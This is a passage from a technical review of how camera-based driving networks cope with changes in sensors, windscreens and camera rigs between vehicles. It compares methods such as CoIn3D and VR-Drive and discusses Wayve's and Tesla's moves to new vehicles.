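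Problems were more common when the repair included calibration, but calibration may not have caused them. Auto Service World quotes IIHS as saying that carmakers require calibration whenever a sensor is removed, and that it is also an early step in fixing a feature that is already malfunctioning, so the repairs that included it were probably more difficult. The survey relies on owners' reports, and Mueller, who designed it, told Autobody News that it cannot show how common the problem is among all registered cars. It also covers radar-based systems, so its percentages don't measure how often cameras fail.

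Cost may discourage owners from having the camera calibrated properly after a windscreen replacement. According to IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs*, a simple windscreen replacement can cost as little as $250, but cars with front crash prevention were much more likely to have glass claims of $1,000 or more, and calibration probably accounts for much of the difference.

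### Colour, bit depth and exposure

Two cameras with identical geometry can record different pixel values. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, isolated such differences in simulation. They rendered city scenes by tracing rays of light, calculated what various sensors would record, and trained Mask R-CNN, a network that marks objects in images, on each sensor's images. The scores below are average precision for cars, from 0 to 1, and vary by less than 0.01 when the training is repeated. They measure whether the network finds a car in the image, but not how accurately it judges the car's distance.

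| Change from training sensor to new sensor | Direct transfer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Monochrome to colour (RGB) | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| 10-bit to 16-bit colour | 0.718 | 0.792 |
| 8-bit to 10-bit monochrome | 0.623 | 0.786 |
| 10-bit to 8-bit monochrome | 0.717 | 0.786 |
| 8-bit to 10-bit colour | 0.097 | 0.790 |
| 10-bit to 8-bit colour | 0.213 | 0.375 |
| Exposure for the centre of the image to exposure for its brightest part | 0.706 | 0.712 |

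The colour filter on the sensor made almost no difference for cars. Traffic lights could be another matter, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Bit depth determines how many brightness levels a sensor can distinguish, 256 for 8 bits and 1,024 for 10. A network trained and tested on 16-bit images did no better than one trained and tested on 10-bit images, so the extra levels contained little useful information. If a network trained at one of these depths does worse at the other, the cause must be mostly unfamiliar pixel values, which preprocessing should be able to convert. Moving to 8 bits also loses information, especially in dark areas, where a car in shadow may span only a few levels.

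Image processing before the network can matter as much as the sensor. A colour sensor measures only one colour at each pixel, and demosaicking fills in the others from neighbouring pixels. Demosaicking raised the oracle's score from 0.375 to 0.800 for 8-bit colour images but made no significant difference at 10 or 16 bits. Liu and colleagues also varied gamma, the exponent of the curve that brightens dark areas. Networks trained and tested with the same gamma scored about equally well whatever its value, but transfer was poor when the exponents differed by more than 0.1. A gamma curve is reversible apart from rounding, so if both exponents are known, software can correct most of this difference.

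Exposure is different because retraining barely helps (last row of the table). If the camera sets its exposure by the brightest part of the scene, often the sky, the street can become too dark. The score then falls from 0.793 to 0.706, and a network trained on such images reaches only 0.712. The loss comes from the poor quality of the images rather than their unfamiliarity, so a brightness correction would not recover much of it either.

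Results for pixel size combine photometric and geometric effects, because Liu and colleagues kept the sensor's area constant. Larger pixels therefore also meant fewer pixels and a shorter focal length in pixels. Networks transferred well to pixels half as large as those in training, but poorly to larger ones. Resizing the images would correct the focal length but could not restore detail that the larger pixels did not record.

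### Transfer between real sensors

Carmakers can give a network the sensor's raw data or first run them through an image signal processor, which demosaics them and adjusts colour and brightness. *RAWild* (2026) argues that raw data differ far more between sensors than processed images do, because sensors vary in exposure, bit depth and sensitivity to colours. Before detection, it applies learned brightness and colour adjustments to the whole image and to local areas.

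The loss in performance depends on the pair of sensors. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) found only a slight drop in object detection when a network trained on data from a Nikon D3200 ran on data with the colour response of an iPhone X or a Samsung S9. But moving from an iPhone XS Max to the Samsung reduced a baseline network's score from 57.55 to 48.80.

A learned image processor can itself depend too much on one sensor. *UniISP* (2026) trained one on low-light images from a Sony camera and applied it to images from a Nikon. The detector scored 32.1 mAP, 2.1 points less than with raw data and no such processor. The paper calls this reasonable transfer, but on the Nikon images the processor did more harm than good. When trained on Nikon images, it gave the best result in the comparison. (None of these three papers tests driving.)

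### What the sensor did not record

Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, it records any brighter light as the same value. Darkening the image afterwards turns the white area grey but does not bring back the brake light or lane line inside it. The automotive sensor that Liu and colleagues simulated has a dynamic range of 55 decibels, a ratio of about 560 to 1 between the brightest and darkest light it can measure. The range of brightness at a tunnel exit on a sunny day can easily exceed that.

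High-dynamic-range cameras combine several exposures. The 2, 4 and 8 ms exposures in the simulation increase the range fourfold. If the camera takes them one after the other, a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 28 cm over the three exposures, so they do not match exactly. Very short exposures also collect little light, which increases noise. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), from the same research group, found that exposure time significantly affected how well a network detected cars at different distances.

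Stray light inside the lens causes flare, which reduces contrast in ways that depend on where the light source is, so a single brightness curve cannot remove it. The method proposed in *RAW-Adapter* performed less well at object detection in some conditions, including flare and overexposure. Compression also permanently discards fine detail.

A rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row, changes the geometry. If the readout takes 20 ms and the car is turning at 20° per second, the camera turns 0.4° between the first row and the last, so upright posts lean in the image. If the rotation is known, software can correct each row exactly. Correcting for the car's forward movement would require the distance to each object, as with any other change of camera position.

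### Lens blur and the windscreen

Small variations in a windscreen's shape and thickness distort the light that reaches the camera behind it. In *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) simulated this effect. They described each windscreen by a few coefficients, calculated how it spreads a point of light over the sensor, and blurred test images accordingly. The simplest distortion only deflects the light, which shifts the image. Defocus blurs the image in all directions, and astigmatism blurs it more in one direction than in another.

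They tested two networks. One was trained to label every pixel of KITTI images, which came from cameras on a car's roof, so none of its training images were taken through a windscreen. The other was a network for several driving tasks from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. Both performed worse as the blur increased, and defocus reduced performance the most. The KITTI network also became overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. An earlier study that Wolf and colleagues cite found that windscreen distortions reduced the accuracy of traffic-sign recognition by up to ten per cent.

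Standard windscreen tests do not predict these losses well. Manufacturers measure refractive power, which is how strongly the glass acts as a lens, and suppliers of driver-assistance systems have begun to specify the contrast at one level of detail. In the simulation, networks performed differently behind windscreens that had the same value on either measure. Measures that cover all levels of detail predicted performance better. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) adds that the windscreen and the lens form a single optical system, so a windscreen that passes its factory test can still give a poor image with a particular camera, and one that fails may be good enough.

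Windscreen blur affects telephoto cameras most. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (Wolf, Braun and Ulrich, 2024) explains that this blur used to be smaller than one pixel on ordinary cameras, but no longer is with long lenses. PAVE's telephoto camera has 6.5 times the focal length of its wide one, so blur that covers a fifth of a pixel in the wide image would cover 1.3 pixels in the telephoto image, which the vehicle needs for distant objects.

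If the blur is known, sharpening can restore some of the weakened contrast, but it also amplifies noise and cannot restore detail that has disappeared completely. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich instead estimate the windscreen's distortions and use them to correct the network's confidence. Other parts of the system can then rely less on the camera when that confidence is low, although the detail is still missing. Every windscreen has its own pattern of distortions, so replacing one can change both the position and the sharpness of the image. Recalibration corrects the shift but does not remove the new blur.

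## Do camera-aware networks and varied training views transfer better?

A network can be trained to work with different cameras, instead of relying on geometric normalisation to make a new camera's images look like the old one's. In **camera conditioning**, the network receives the camera's parameters as an input and learns to interpret the image accordingly. The network can also be trained on varied views, which show the road from many camera positions. In transfers between public datasets, a detector that combines the two methods closes 61% to 77% of the gap between direct transfer and the oracle. In the one transfer where researchers tested them separately, each method closed much less of the gap on its own.

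### Telling the network which camera took the image

A convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, computes each feature from a small patch of the image, using the same weights everywhere. Its input doesn't include the lens or the patch's position in the image. *CAM-Convs* (Facil, Ummenhofer and colleagues, 2019), a method for estimating depth from single images, adds input channels computed from the intrinsics, such as the angle between each pixel's ray and the camera's line of sight. At the edge of an image, this angle is 32.5° for a 65° lens and 60° for a 120° lens, so the channels differ between the two lenses even where the pixels look alike.

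Kuang and colleagues tested CAM-Convs on the transfers between public datasets and compared it with their own method, CoIn3D. The table gives NDS* for detectors based on BEVDepth.

| Transfer | Direct transfer | CAM-Convs | CoIn3D | Oracle | Gap closed by CoIn3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 0.178 | 0.185 | 0.513 | 0.649 | 71% |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 0.296 | 0.316 | 0.534 | 0.684 | 61% |
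| Waymo → nuScenes | 0.133 | 0.215 | 0.481 | 0.587 | 77% |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 0.213 | 0.181 | 0.452 | 0.587 | 64% |

CAM-Convs makes little difference, and it lowers the score when a network trained on Lyft is tested on nuScenes. The score rises when the network is trained on Waymo instead, but almost all of that gain comes from better estimates of car sizes, and mAP rises only from 0.032 to 0.038.

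Kuang and colleagues' explanation is that CAM-Convs was developed for depth prediction and does not address multi-camera detection. The training data may matter more. All Waymo cameras have the same focal length, so the extra channels barely vary in training and the network learns little from them. In nuScenes, only the rear camera has a different focal length. BEVDepth has the same problem with its small module that adjusts image features according to the camera's parameters.

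### CoIn3D's four maps

CoIn3D works out more of the geometry in advance, so the network has less to learn from examples. It uses the calibration to compute four maps, each with one or more numbers for every image position.

CoIn3D's inverse focal map compensates for differences in focal length. A lens with $k$ times the focal length makes a car at the same distance cover $k^2$ times as many pixels, so CoIn3D multiplies all image features by $1/f^2$, with $f$ in units of 500 pixels. For images reduced to a width of 704 pixels, the factor is 0.83 for the nuScenes front camera and 0.44 for Waymo's. This may help partly because detectors like BEVDepth add up the features of all image patches that land in the same grid cell. Without the correction, a car seen through a longer lens would produce a larger total in its cell than any car at that distance in training. Unlike an extra channel, the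 multiplication has an effect even if the network has learned nothing about focal lengths.

The ground depth map gives the distance that each pixel would have if it showed a flat road. The calibration determines the plane of the road in camera coordinates, $Ax+By+Cz+D=0$, and the ray through pixel $(u,v)$ meets it at the depth

$$z(u,v)=-\frac{D}{A\,\frac{u-c_x}{f_x}+B\,\frac{v-c_y}{f_y}+C}$$

For a level camera at height $H$, the map's values follow the same contact-row formula, $fH/(v-v_0)$. In the earlier example with the camera at 2.0 m, the map's value is 50 m in the row 40 pixels below the horizon. Whatever the camera's height, the network only has to find where the tyres touch the road and use the value there.

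The ground gradient map describes how much this distance grows from one image row to the next. A network trained at one camera height overfits to this pattern. The differences between rows are tiny close to the vehicle and increase quickly farther away, so CoIn3D converts each difference $g$ to $\log(1/g+1)$. At a distance of 50 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the result is 0.47 for a camera 1.5 m above the ground and 0.59 for one at 2.0 m.

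The fourth map describes each pixel's ray as a line in vehicle coordinates. It uses Plücker coordinates, which consist of a direction $d$ and a moment $m$ with three numbers each:

$$d=RK^{-1}x,\qquad m=t\times d$$

Here $R$ and $t$ convert from camera to vehicle coordinates, so $t$ is the camera's position. The moment determines the line's position. A ray that points straight ahead along the vehicle's centreline, 1.5 m above the ground, has the moment $(0, 1.5, 0)$ wherever the camera sits on that line. Moving the camera forward does change the moment of a ray that points left, because that ray then runs along a different line.

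A small convolution layer combines the last three maps into an embedding and adds it to the features. CoIn3D also appends the maps to the image and the features. In a short training run, appending the maps alone scored 0.391, compared with 0.463 for the full method, so how the geometry enters the network also affects the score.

Conditioning discards no pixels and causes no blur, but it depends on calibration as much as warping does. If the calibration file's pitch is 1° off, the ground depth map assigns about 32 m or 120 m, depending on the direction of the error, to the row where a car 50 m away meets the road. A heavy load in the boot has a similar effect because it tilts the car's body. Kuang and colleagues did not test CoIn3D with faulty calibration.

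### Conditioning needs varied cameras

CoIn3D also varies the training images by resizing recorded images at random to imitate other focal lengths and rendering further images from new camera positions. It renders them with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a graphics processor can draw from any viewpoint. Fitting the blobs to a scene normally takes a lot of computing, but Kuang and colleagues skip this fitting by placing blobs of preset sizes at the coloured points of their lidar-based reconstruction. They can then draw about 450 images per second, fast enough to produce new views during training.

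They tested the two parts of CoIn3D separately on the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo. Each cell gives NDS*, then mAP.

| Conditioning | Recorded images only | With resized and rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.224 / 0.041 |
| BEVDepth's own | 0.178 / 0.040 | 0.347 / 0.190 |
| CoIn3D's maps | 0.358 / 0.215 | 0.513 / 0.381 |
| Both | – | 0.504 / 0.381 |

Training on varied images without conditioning the network on the camera leaves mAP as low as in direct transfer. The small rise in NDS* comes from better estimates of which way cars face. The size formula predicts the low mAP. A car 36 pixels wide is 50 m away if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, but 35 m away at 700 pixels and 70 m away at 1,400. A network trained on all three lenses without the focal length as an input can only estimate a distance in between.

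BEVDepth's own conditioning barely helped after training on recorded images, but training on varied images raised the network's mAP from 0.040 to 0.190. CAM-Convs might also improve with varied images, but Kuang and colleagues did not test this.

Most of the benefit of the four maps comes from the focal length. With varied images, the inverse focal map alone raises NDS* from 0.224 to 0.462. The ground depth map adds 0.036 and reduces the average position error from 0.81 to 0.70 m. The gradient map and the Plücker rays add less than 0.01 each, but this understates the value of the rays because they partly duplicate the ground depth map. In the short training run, adding only the rays to the inverse focal map helped about as much as adding only ground depth.

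Resizing recorded images raises the score from 0.358 to 0.418, and rendered views raise it to 0.513. Rendering is therefore worth the effort, and it presumably helps more than resizing because it also varies the height and direction of the cameras.

### How new were the new cameras?

CoIn3D trained on views much like those from Waymo's cameras, although it used no Waymo images. Its varied training images cover focal lengths from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original, camera heights from 1.5 to 2.2 m, and directions up to 20° to either side. For the nuScenes front camera at an image width of 704 pixels, the focal lengths range from 385 to 770 pixels. Waymo's is 752 and Lyft's are 506 and 403, and the heights and directions of their cameras are also within the training ranges. Some of their cameras are in positions the training images don't cover. For example, Lyft's rear camera is 80 cm farther forward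 than that of nuScenes, and Waymo's front-left camera is 40 cm closer to the centreline. A 120° lens, with a focal length of about 200 pixels at this width, would be far outside the training ranges, as would a camera on a bumper or a truck's roof.

On Waymo's rig, CoIn3D seems to remove most of the camera effect. The comparison that shows nuScenes scenes through both rigs excludes differences in streets and labels. In it, CoIn3D scores 0.524, against 0.342 for direct transfer and 0.554 for the oracle, so it closes 86% of the gap. However, the same renderer produced CoIn3D's training images and the test images. CoIn3D had therefore trained on the flaws this renderer leaves when a camera moves, while the direct-transfer detector had not, and this may account for part of the gain.

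The maps also work for detectors that do not estimate depth explicitly, unlike rescaling the predicted depth. CoIn3D raises NDS* from 0.115 to 0.377 for BEVFormer and from 0.046 to 0.456 for PETR when the detectors are trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft. PETR does worse on Waymo, scoring 0.309 with an average position error of 1.14 m.

Accuracy on the original cameras changes little. It rises from 0.587 to 0.630 on nuScenes and from 0.684 to 0.699 on Lyft. It falls from 0.649 to 0.630 on Waymo, where Kuang and colleagues trained on only every fourth frame.

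The ground maps assume a flat road, so the researchers also tested six hilly Waymo sequences with 16 to 22 m of elevation change. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.602 there and one trained on Waymo scored 0.702, about the same difference as on all roads. This is reassuring, but crests and dips are a harder test than elevation change alone. On a steady climb, the road is still flat relative to the car, but at a crest or dip the gradient changes between the car and the object ahead, so the assumption fails.

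### Correct geometry can be unfamiliar

Hashimoto and colleagues gave their planner accurate camera geometry but trained it on a single rig, and it failed when the cameras were moved one metre forward. When the position embeddings used the original extrinsics, which were now wrong, the planner recovered almost completely, and its collision rate fell from 5.21% to 0.29%.

The reason lies in how the embeddings arise. For each pixel $x$ with estimated depth $D$, the planner computes a position in vehicle coordinates,

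$$p=R\,(D\,K^{-1}x)+t$$

and converts its coordinates into sines and cosines of various wavelengths. A small network turns these into a vector, which the planner adds to the pixel's features. Since the training cameras never moved, all the positions that one pixel received in training lie on one fixed line.

If the front camera moves forward by a metre, the line through a pixel near the centre of its image hardly changes. The new positions are like those of objects a metre farther away, which occurred in training. For a camera that looks sideways, the whole line shifts a metre ahead, to positions that this pixel never had in training. The test results fit this explanation, because restoring the old extrinsics for the four side cameras alone removed most of the error. (The side cameras also outnumber the others.)

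The sines and cosines can amplify the shift, because a component with a wavelength of 2 m changes sign when the position moves by 1 m. Using the old extrinsics restores familiar values but places every object one metre too far back. Objects ahead seem a metre nearer, which is a small error on the safe side, but objects behind seem a metre farther away.

CoIn3D's Plücker rays could cause the same problem. Its training images shift the cameras by at most 20 cm lengthwise, so a one-metre shift would give the side cameras moments far outside the training range. The dataset transfers hardly test this, because the side cameras differ by at most 40 cm lengthwise. The largest difference, 80 cm, is between rear cameras, which look along the direction of the shift.

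Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that planners should first build a 3D representation of the scene, such as a BEV grid, which depends less on where the cameras are. VAD, which uses a BEV grid, kept an L2 error of about 0.7 m when the cameras were moved forward. A planner could also keep its embeddings and train with cameras in many positions.

### Rendering for a known vehicle

Recording with cameras in many positions is expensive, so researchers mostly use **novel view synthesis**, which renders recorded scenes as seen from other camera positions. The mapping study *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2023) was an early application to driving, and Cho and colleagues later adapted its camera changes for their benchmark.

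If the manufacturer knows the new vehicle's camera rig, it can render the training views it needs. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* tested this for the move from an SUV to a subcompact with cameras 50 cm lower. Direct transfer reduced mAP by an average of 18.5%. Training on images rendered for the subcompact cut this loss to 7.8%. Most of the improvement came from better estimates of distance and position. The camera change had increased the average position error by 0.34 m, and rendering reduced this increase to 0.09 m.

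The detectors whose performance had dropped the most also improved the most. StreamPETR, a version of PETR that carries information about objects from frame to frame, gained 27.5% in mAP, and its final position error was only 0.02 m above the comparison value. These are good results for a camera change that an image warp can only approximate, but the streets, traffic and cameras were all simulated.

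### VR-Drive's random viewpoints

Cho and colleagues wanted one planner for many vehicles, so they trained VR-Drive on random viewpoints rather than those of a particular target vehicle. Fitting a separate 3D model to every scene in the training set would have taken too long, so VR-Drive includes a network that predicts the Gaussian blobs directly from the current images. The network estimates a depth for each pixel, which gives a blob's position, and then the blob's size, orientation, opacity and colour. VR-Drive uses these blobs to render the scene with a randomly chosen camera pitch, height and forward position. The planner receives either the original or the rendered images and learns to follow the same recorded path from both.

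Rendered images contain errors, especially in areas that were hidden from the original camera and on surfaces without texture. Three measures limit the damage:

- VR-Drive renders the original view back from the new one and compares the result with the real image, which penalises errors in the reconstruction.
- A memory keeps the features of confidently detected objects from earlier frames, which may have used other viewpoints. The network combines them with the current features, so it learns a representation that fits several viewpoints.
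- For each confidently detected object, training pulls the features from the rendered view towards those from the original view. It leaves the original features fixed, so errors in the rendered image cannot spoil them.

In an open-loop comparison, the planner without any of these additions averaged an L2 error of 0.91 m over the five camera changes. Learning to reconstruct the scene without using the rendered images for planning reduced the error only to 0.90 m. Planning from the rendered images reduced it to 0.79 m, and the three measures together reduced it to 0.68 m. With the original cameras, the L2 error fell from 0.63 to 0.60 m and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.06%.

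The table compares VR-Drive with Hashimoto and colleagues' planner, which was trained only on the original views. Each cell gives the L2 error in metres, then the collision rate as a percentage.

| Cameras | VR-Drive | Hashimoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.49 / 0.32 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.21 |
| 1.0 m higher | 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.42 |
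| 0.7 m lower | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| 1.0 m forward | 0.72 / 0.13 | 6.61 / 5.21 |

VR-Drive is much steadier, particularly when the cameras move forward. After every camera change, its collision rate stays below the 0.19% of AD-MLP, the planner that uses no images. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive exceed that rate in four of the five cases. The other planner has lower L2 error in four rows, but it collides more often even with the original cameras, so the difference in collisions is not all due to viewpoint.

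VR-Drive might have an unfair advantage in this test, because the test images were also rendered and it had learned to tolerate rendering errors. Cho and colleagues reduced this concern by using a different renderer for the test. Their closed-loop test in CARLA avoids it. In CARLA, VR-Drive's driving score averaged 88.25 over the five camera changes, compared with 48.25 for the same planner without the additions. With the cameras moved a metre forward, the scores were 95.88 and 35.95.

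### Beyond the sampled range

The five camera changes labelled "unseen" in the benchmark lie exactly at the limits of VR-Drive's training range. In training, the pitch varied from −10° to +5°, the height from −0.7 to +1.0 m and the forward position from −0.2 to +1.0 m.

Cho and colleagues therefore also trained with a narrower range, which extended only about half as far as the test changes. The average L2 error over the five changes rose from 0.68 m with the full range to 0.82 m, compared with 0.91 m for the planner without additions. The collision rate rose less, from 0.11% to 0.13%, compared with 0.30% without additions. Cho and colleagues call the performance consistent, which is fair for collisions, but the narrower range lost more than half of the improvement in L2 error.

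Training on a wider range of views than the test required did not increase the error. With pitch from −15° to +10° and correspondingly larger shifts, the L2 error stayed at 0.68 m on the changed cameras and 0.60 m on the original ones. A manufacturer can therefore sample a wide range of views, at least until the renderer has to fill in too much of the image. VR-Drive did not vary the lens or the number of cameras, so these results do not cover a move to a wider lens. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that calibration errors can worsen its results.

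### Training on several rigs

Images from several real rigs would contain no rendering errors. Bader and colleagues tested multi-rig training in their simulator by training BEVFusion on six rigs at once. They took a different part of the scenes from each rig to keep the total amount of data the same as for a single rig. They then tested the detector on three other rigs and compared its mAP with that of detectors trained on those rigs.

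The detector's performance fell by 38% on an SUV, 71% on a sports car and 48% on a heavy goods vehicle. These losses were smaller on average and varied less than those from training on one rig, but the best single-rig transfers had smaller losses still. Performance fell on the heavy goods vehicle even though it has 75° and 120° cameras, as does the fire truck in the training set.

The small amount of data may explain part of this result. The benchmark has 4,800 samples for training and validation, so each of the six rigs contributed only about 800. A detector that scores around 0.16 mAP on its own rig has probably not seen enough scenes. Holding the volume constant is the right way to isolate the effect of variety, but a manufacturer with several vehicle models would normally combine their data.

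Adding training data from more rigs does not automatically help, though. Kuang and colleagues trained detectors on nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo together and tested them on each dataset. The table gives NDS* averaged over cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers.

| Tested on | Trained on this dataset only | Trained on all three | Trained on all three with CoIn3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.335 | 0.350 | 0.441 |
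| Lyft | 0.390 | 0.406 | 0.532 |
| Waymo | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.463 |

Simply combining the datasets changed the scores by less than 0.02, possibly because each dataset has its own streets and image style as well as its own cameras. A network can then learn a separate distance rule for each dataset instead of one rule that includes the focal length. Combining the datasets with CoIn3D raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14 over training on one dataset. Some of this gain may come from CoIn3D itself rather than the additional data, but CoIn3D improved car detection on a single dataset by at most 0.043.

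These detectors were trained on all three rigs, so the table does not show how they would perform on a fourth. It suggests that Bader and colleagues' result could improve with more data if the network also had better information about its cameras. Mixed training had a clearer benefit in Stelzer and colleagues' simulator tests, where only the sensors' positions varied, not the lenses. A more conclusive test would increase the number of rigs and the amount of data separately, with and without conditioning, and measure performance on a new rig.

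### Networks pretrained on many cameras

Some recent networks learn 3D geometry from large image collections before being used for driving. Of these, DVGT, by Zuo and colleagues, relies least on calibration. It has about 1.7 billion parameters and estimates a 3D position for every pixel from images alone, without intrinsics or extrinsics. Training randomly varied the number of views and the shape of the images so that the network would not depend on one arrangement.

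Zuo and colleagues describe DVGT as adaptable to different camera setups, but they tested it on new scenes from the same five datasets it had trained on. It may have learned to recognise each camera rig from its images and apply that rig's geometry. The differences between datasets support this possibility. The average error of the reconstructed points was 0.40 m on OpenScene, which dominated the training data, and 0.46 m on nuScenes, but 1.71 m on Waymo. Zuo and colleagues note that nuScenes resembles OpenScene, and they attribute the larger error on Waymo to giving it too little weight in training. If they are right, errors could also be large on an entirely new vehicle, which would be absent from the training data.

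DVGT gives positions relative to the vehicle, but images alone contain little information about where on the vehicle the cameras are. Moving all the cameras forward by a metre produces the same images as driving a metre farther, so without extrinsics, no amount of training can enable the network to distinguish the two cases on a straight road.

*Rig3R* (2025) takes information about the camera rig as an input. Like DVGT, it reconstructs scenes and does not plan a path. Bader and colleagues say it is closed source and therefore hard to evaluate independently.

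Hashimoto and colleagues' planner gives a better idea of what pretrained geometry can do for driving. It uses DA3, a pretrained depth network that receives camera parameters, with frozen weights. The planner gets its position embeddings from DA3's depth estimates and draws on DA3's internal features through cross-attention.

DA3's internal features helped the planner more than its depth did. The researchers built the planner on World4Drive, which uses depth from another network, Metric3D. With the cameras a metre higher, replacing Metric3D's depth with DA3's depth alone raised the L2 error from 1.06 to 4.58 m. Keeping Metric3D's depth and adding DA3's features instead lowered the error to 0.83 m, and using both DA3's depth and its features lowered it to 0.63 m. With the cameras 0.7 m lower, adding only the features cut the error from 5.01 to 0.78 m.

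All of these versions failed with cameras mounted a metre further forward, where errors ranged from 4.94 to 7.91 m. They all still used position embeddings learned from one rig. The researchers tested them only open-loop, so it is unknown how the lower errors would affect a vehicle driving from its own images.

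## How do companies move a driving system to a new vehicle?

Companies often say how quickly they fitted a driving system to a new vehicle, but rarely how badly the network drove at first or how much new data it needed. A launch on a second vehicle therefore shows that the move is possible, but not how much of the difficulty came from the cameras.

### Wayve in a Fiat, a Maserati and a Jeep

In October 2026, Wayve and Stellantis demonstrated one driving system in Turin in prototypes of two very different cars. The Fiat 500e is a small electric city car, and the Maserati Grecale is an SUV. Wayve, a London company, supplies the driving software, and Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Maserati, supplies the cars. Both cars offer what the companies call Level 2++ driving, in which the car drives hands-free from door to door but the driver must keep watching the road. Auto.cz's *Jedna AI má řídit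 Fiat, Maserati i Nissan* points out that Level 2++ is not an official category.

According to the companies' account in Motorionline's *Stellantis e Wayve* (2026), the two cars went from integration to road tests in less than four weeks. The companies had put the same core technology into a Jeep Grand Cherokee earlier in the year. In the joint statement Stellantis published in May, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said the teams had brought up a prototype in under two months. The later cars seem to have taken less time, but "bringing up a prototype" and "integration to road tests" may not cover the same work.

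Neither account says how many hours of driving the companies recorded with the new cars, whether they retrained the network, or how often the safety driver had to intervene. The short time doesn't rule out retraining, since one car driven eight hours a day for 20 working days would supply 160 hours of recordings. "The same core technology" could mean an identical network or the same design trained further for each car.

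The companies have not said whether the two cars carried the same sensors. Kendall described the three vehicles as having distinct configurations, and the October account lists sensor placement among the differences the system adapts to. ClubAlfa's *Stellantis tests hands-free AI across three very different vehicles* reports that engineers kept the core software and adjusted its integration for each car's dimensions, dynamics and sensor placement. So the cameras were probably in different places, but their number and lenses are unknown. Carscoops' *Fiat And Maserati Introduce Level 2++ Hands-Free Driving Prototypes* (2026) reports that Wayve's approach uses cameras as the main sensors, adds radar and leaves lidar optional, but this description covers the product in general, not these two prototypes.

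The Fiat 500e is about 1.53 m tall and the Maserati Grecale about 1.67 m. If both have a camera near the top of the windscreen, perhaps at 1.35 m and 1.49 m, a network that had learned only the 500e's camera height and judged distance by the image row where a car meets the road would place cars about 9% too near in the Grecale. The Grecale is also 1.2 m longer, so its front and rear cameras would be much farther apart. These changes are moderate compared with a move to a truck, and much easier to handle than a new lens that nobody has corrected for.

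Wayve attributes the quick transfer to varied training data. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* says the network can adapt in weeks because its training data comes from several countries, vehicles and sensor configurations. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports tens of petabytes of data, some from Wayve's own drivers and some from delivery vans run by Asda, Ocado and DPD. The vans should help in particular with differences in camera height. But varied images helped Kuang and colleagues' detector very little until the network also received the camera geometry, and Wayve and Stellantis don't say in their statements whether Wayve's network receives it.

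Other sources make broader claims than this evidence supports. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that the companies believe the pace of the work validates a model built to generalise across body shapes, dynamics and sensor suites. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invested in Wayve, describes a platform for "any vehicle, anywhere". Stellantis has also invested in Wayve, so it is not an independent judge of the software. Driving Vision News (2026) gives a more specific account of a test drive, but its comment about easy installation in very different vehicles is about the computer in the boot of a Ford Mach-E. The report does not measure how well the network works with other cameras.

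### From a prototype to a car on sale

The four weeks cover only the first stage. ClubAlfa notes that more testing and validation must follow before customers get the system. Stellantis plans its first launch for 2028, in North America. The company has not said which model will come first.

Nissan's project shows more of the intermediate work. Auto.cz reports that Valeo, a parts supplier, will connect Wayve's software to the sensors and the central computer, then verify the whole system with Nissan and Wayve for series production. Nissan also combines the software with its own Ground Truth Perception technology. It listed 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar for the prototype it presented in 2025, which was based on the electric Ariya. The lidar can measure distances that a camera network would otherwise have to estimate, so a successful launch would be weak evidence about cameras. Claims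 Journal's *Stellantis, Wayve Target 2028 Driver-Assist Launch* (2026) gives 2027 as the launch target for Japan.

Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement with Wayve in September 2026. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the software should reach Mercedes-Benz cars within two years. The agreement is evidence that the carmaker expects the transfer to work, but it provides no results yet.

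Stellantis is sharing one system mostly to save money. Its chief executive, Antonio Filosa, expects to spread development costs over many more vehicles, according to ClubAlfa's *Filosa maps out Stellantis’ strategy around iconic brands, AI and hands-free technology*. The saving depends on how much work each additional model still needs, which the companies have not published.

### Tesla's hardware generations

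Tesla has changed cameras between hardware generations. HW3, its third generation, has cameras of about 1.2 megapixels. HW4 (now called AI4), which reached customers in 2023, has cameras of about 5 megapixels and a faster computer. If the field of view were the same, full-size HW4 images would have about twice the focal length in pixels, so a network trained on HW3 images would place every car at about half its true distance.

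Shrinking the images avoids this error, and Tesla probably did this at first. Its release notes for version 13.2 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), from late 2024, list full-resolution AI4 video and networks designed for AI4 as new features. By then the cameras had been on the road for well over a year.

The delay is poor evidence that the new cameras were hard to learn, though. Elon Musk said in 2023 that software for HW4 would lag behind HW3 by at least six months because Tesla was concentrating on the older and far more numerous cars. HW4 cars later moved ahead to versions 13 and 14, while HW3 cars were still on version 12 at the end of 2025. In January 2025, Musk said Tesla would have to replace the HW3 computer for owners who had bought Full Self-Driving, which suggests that computing power was the main obstacle.

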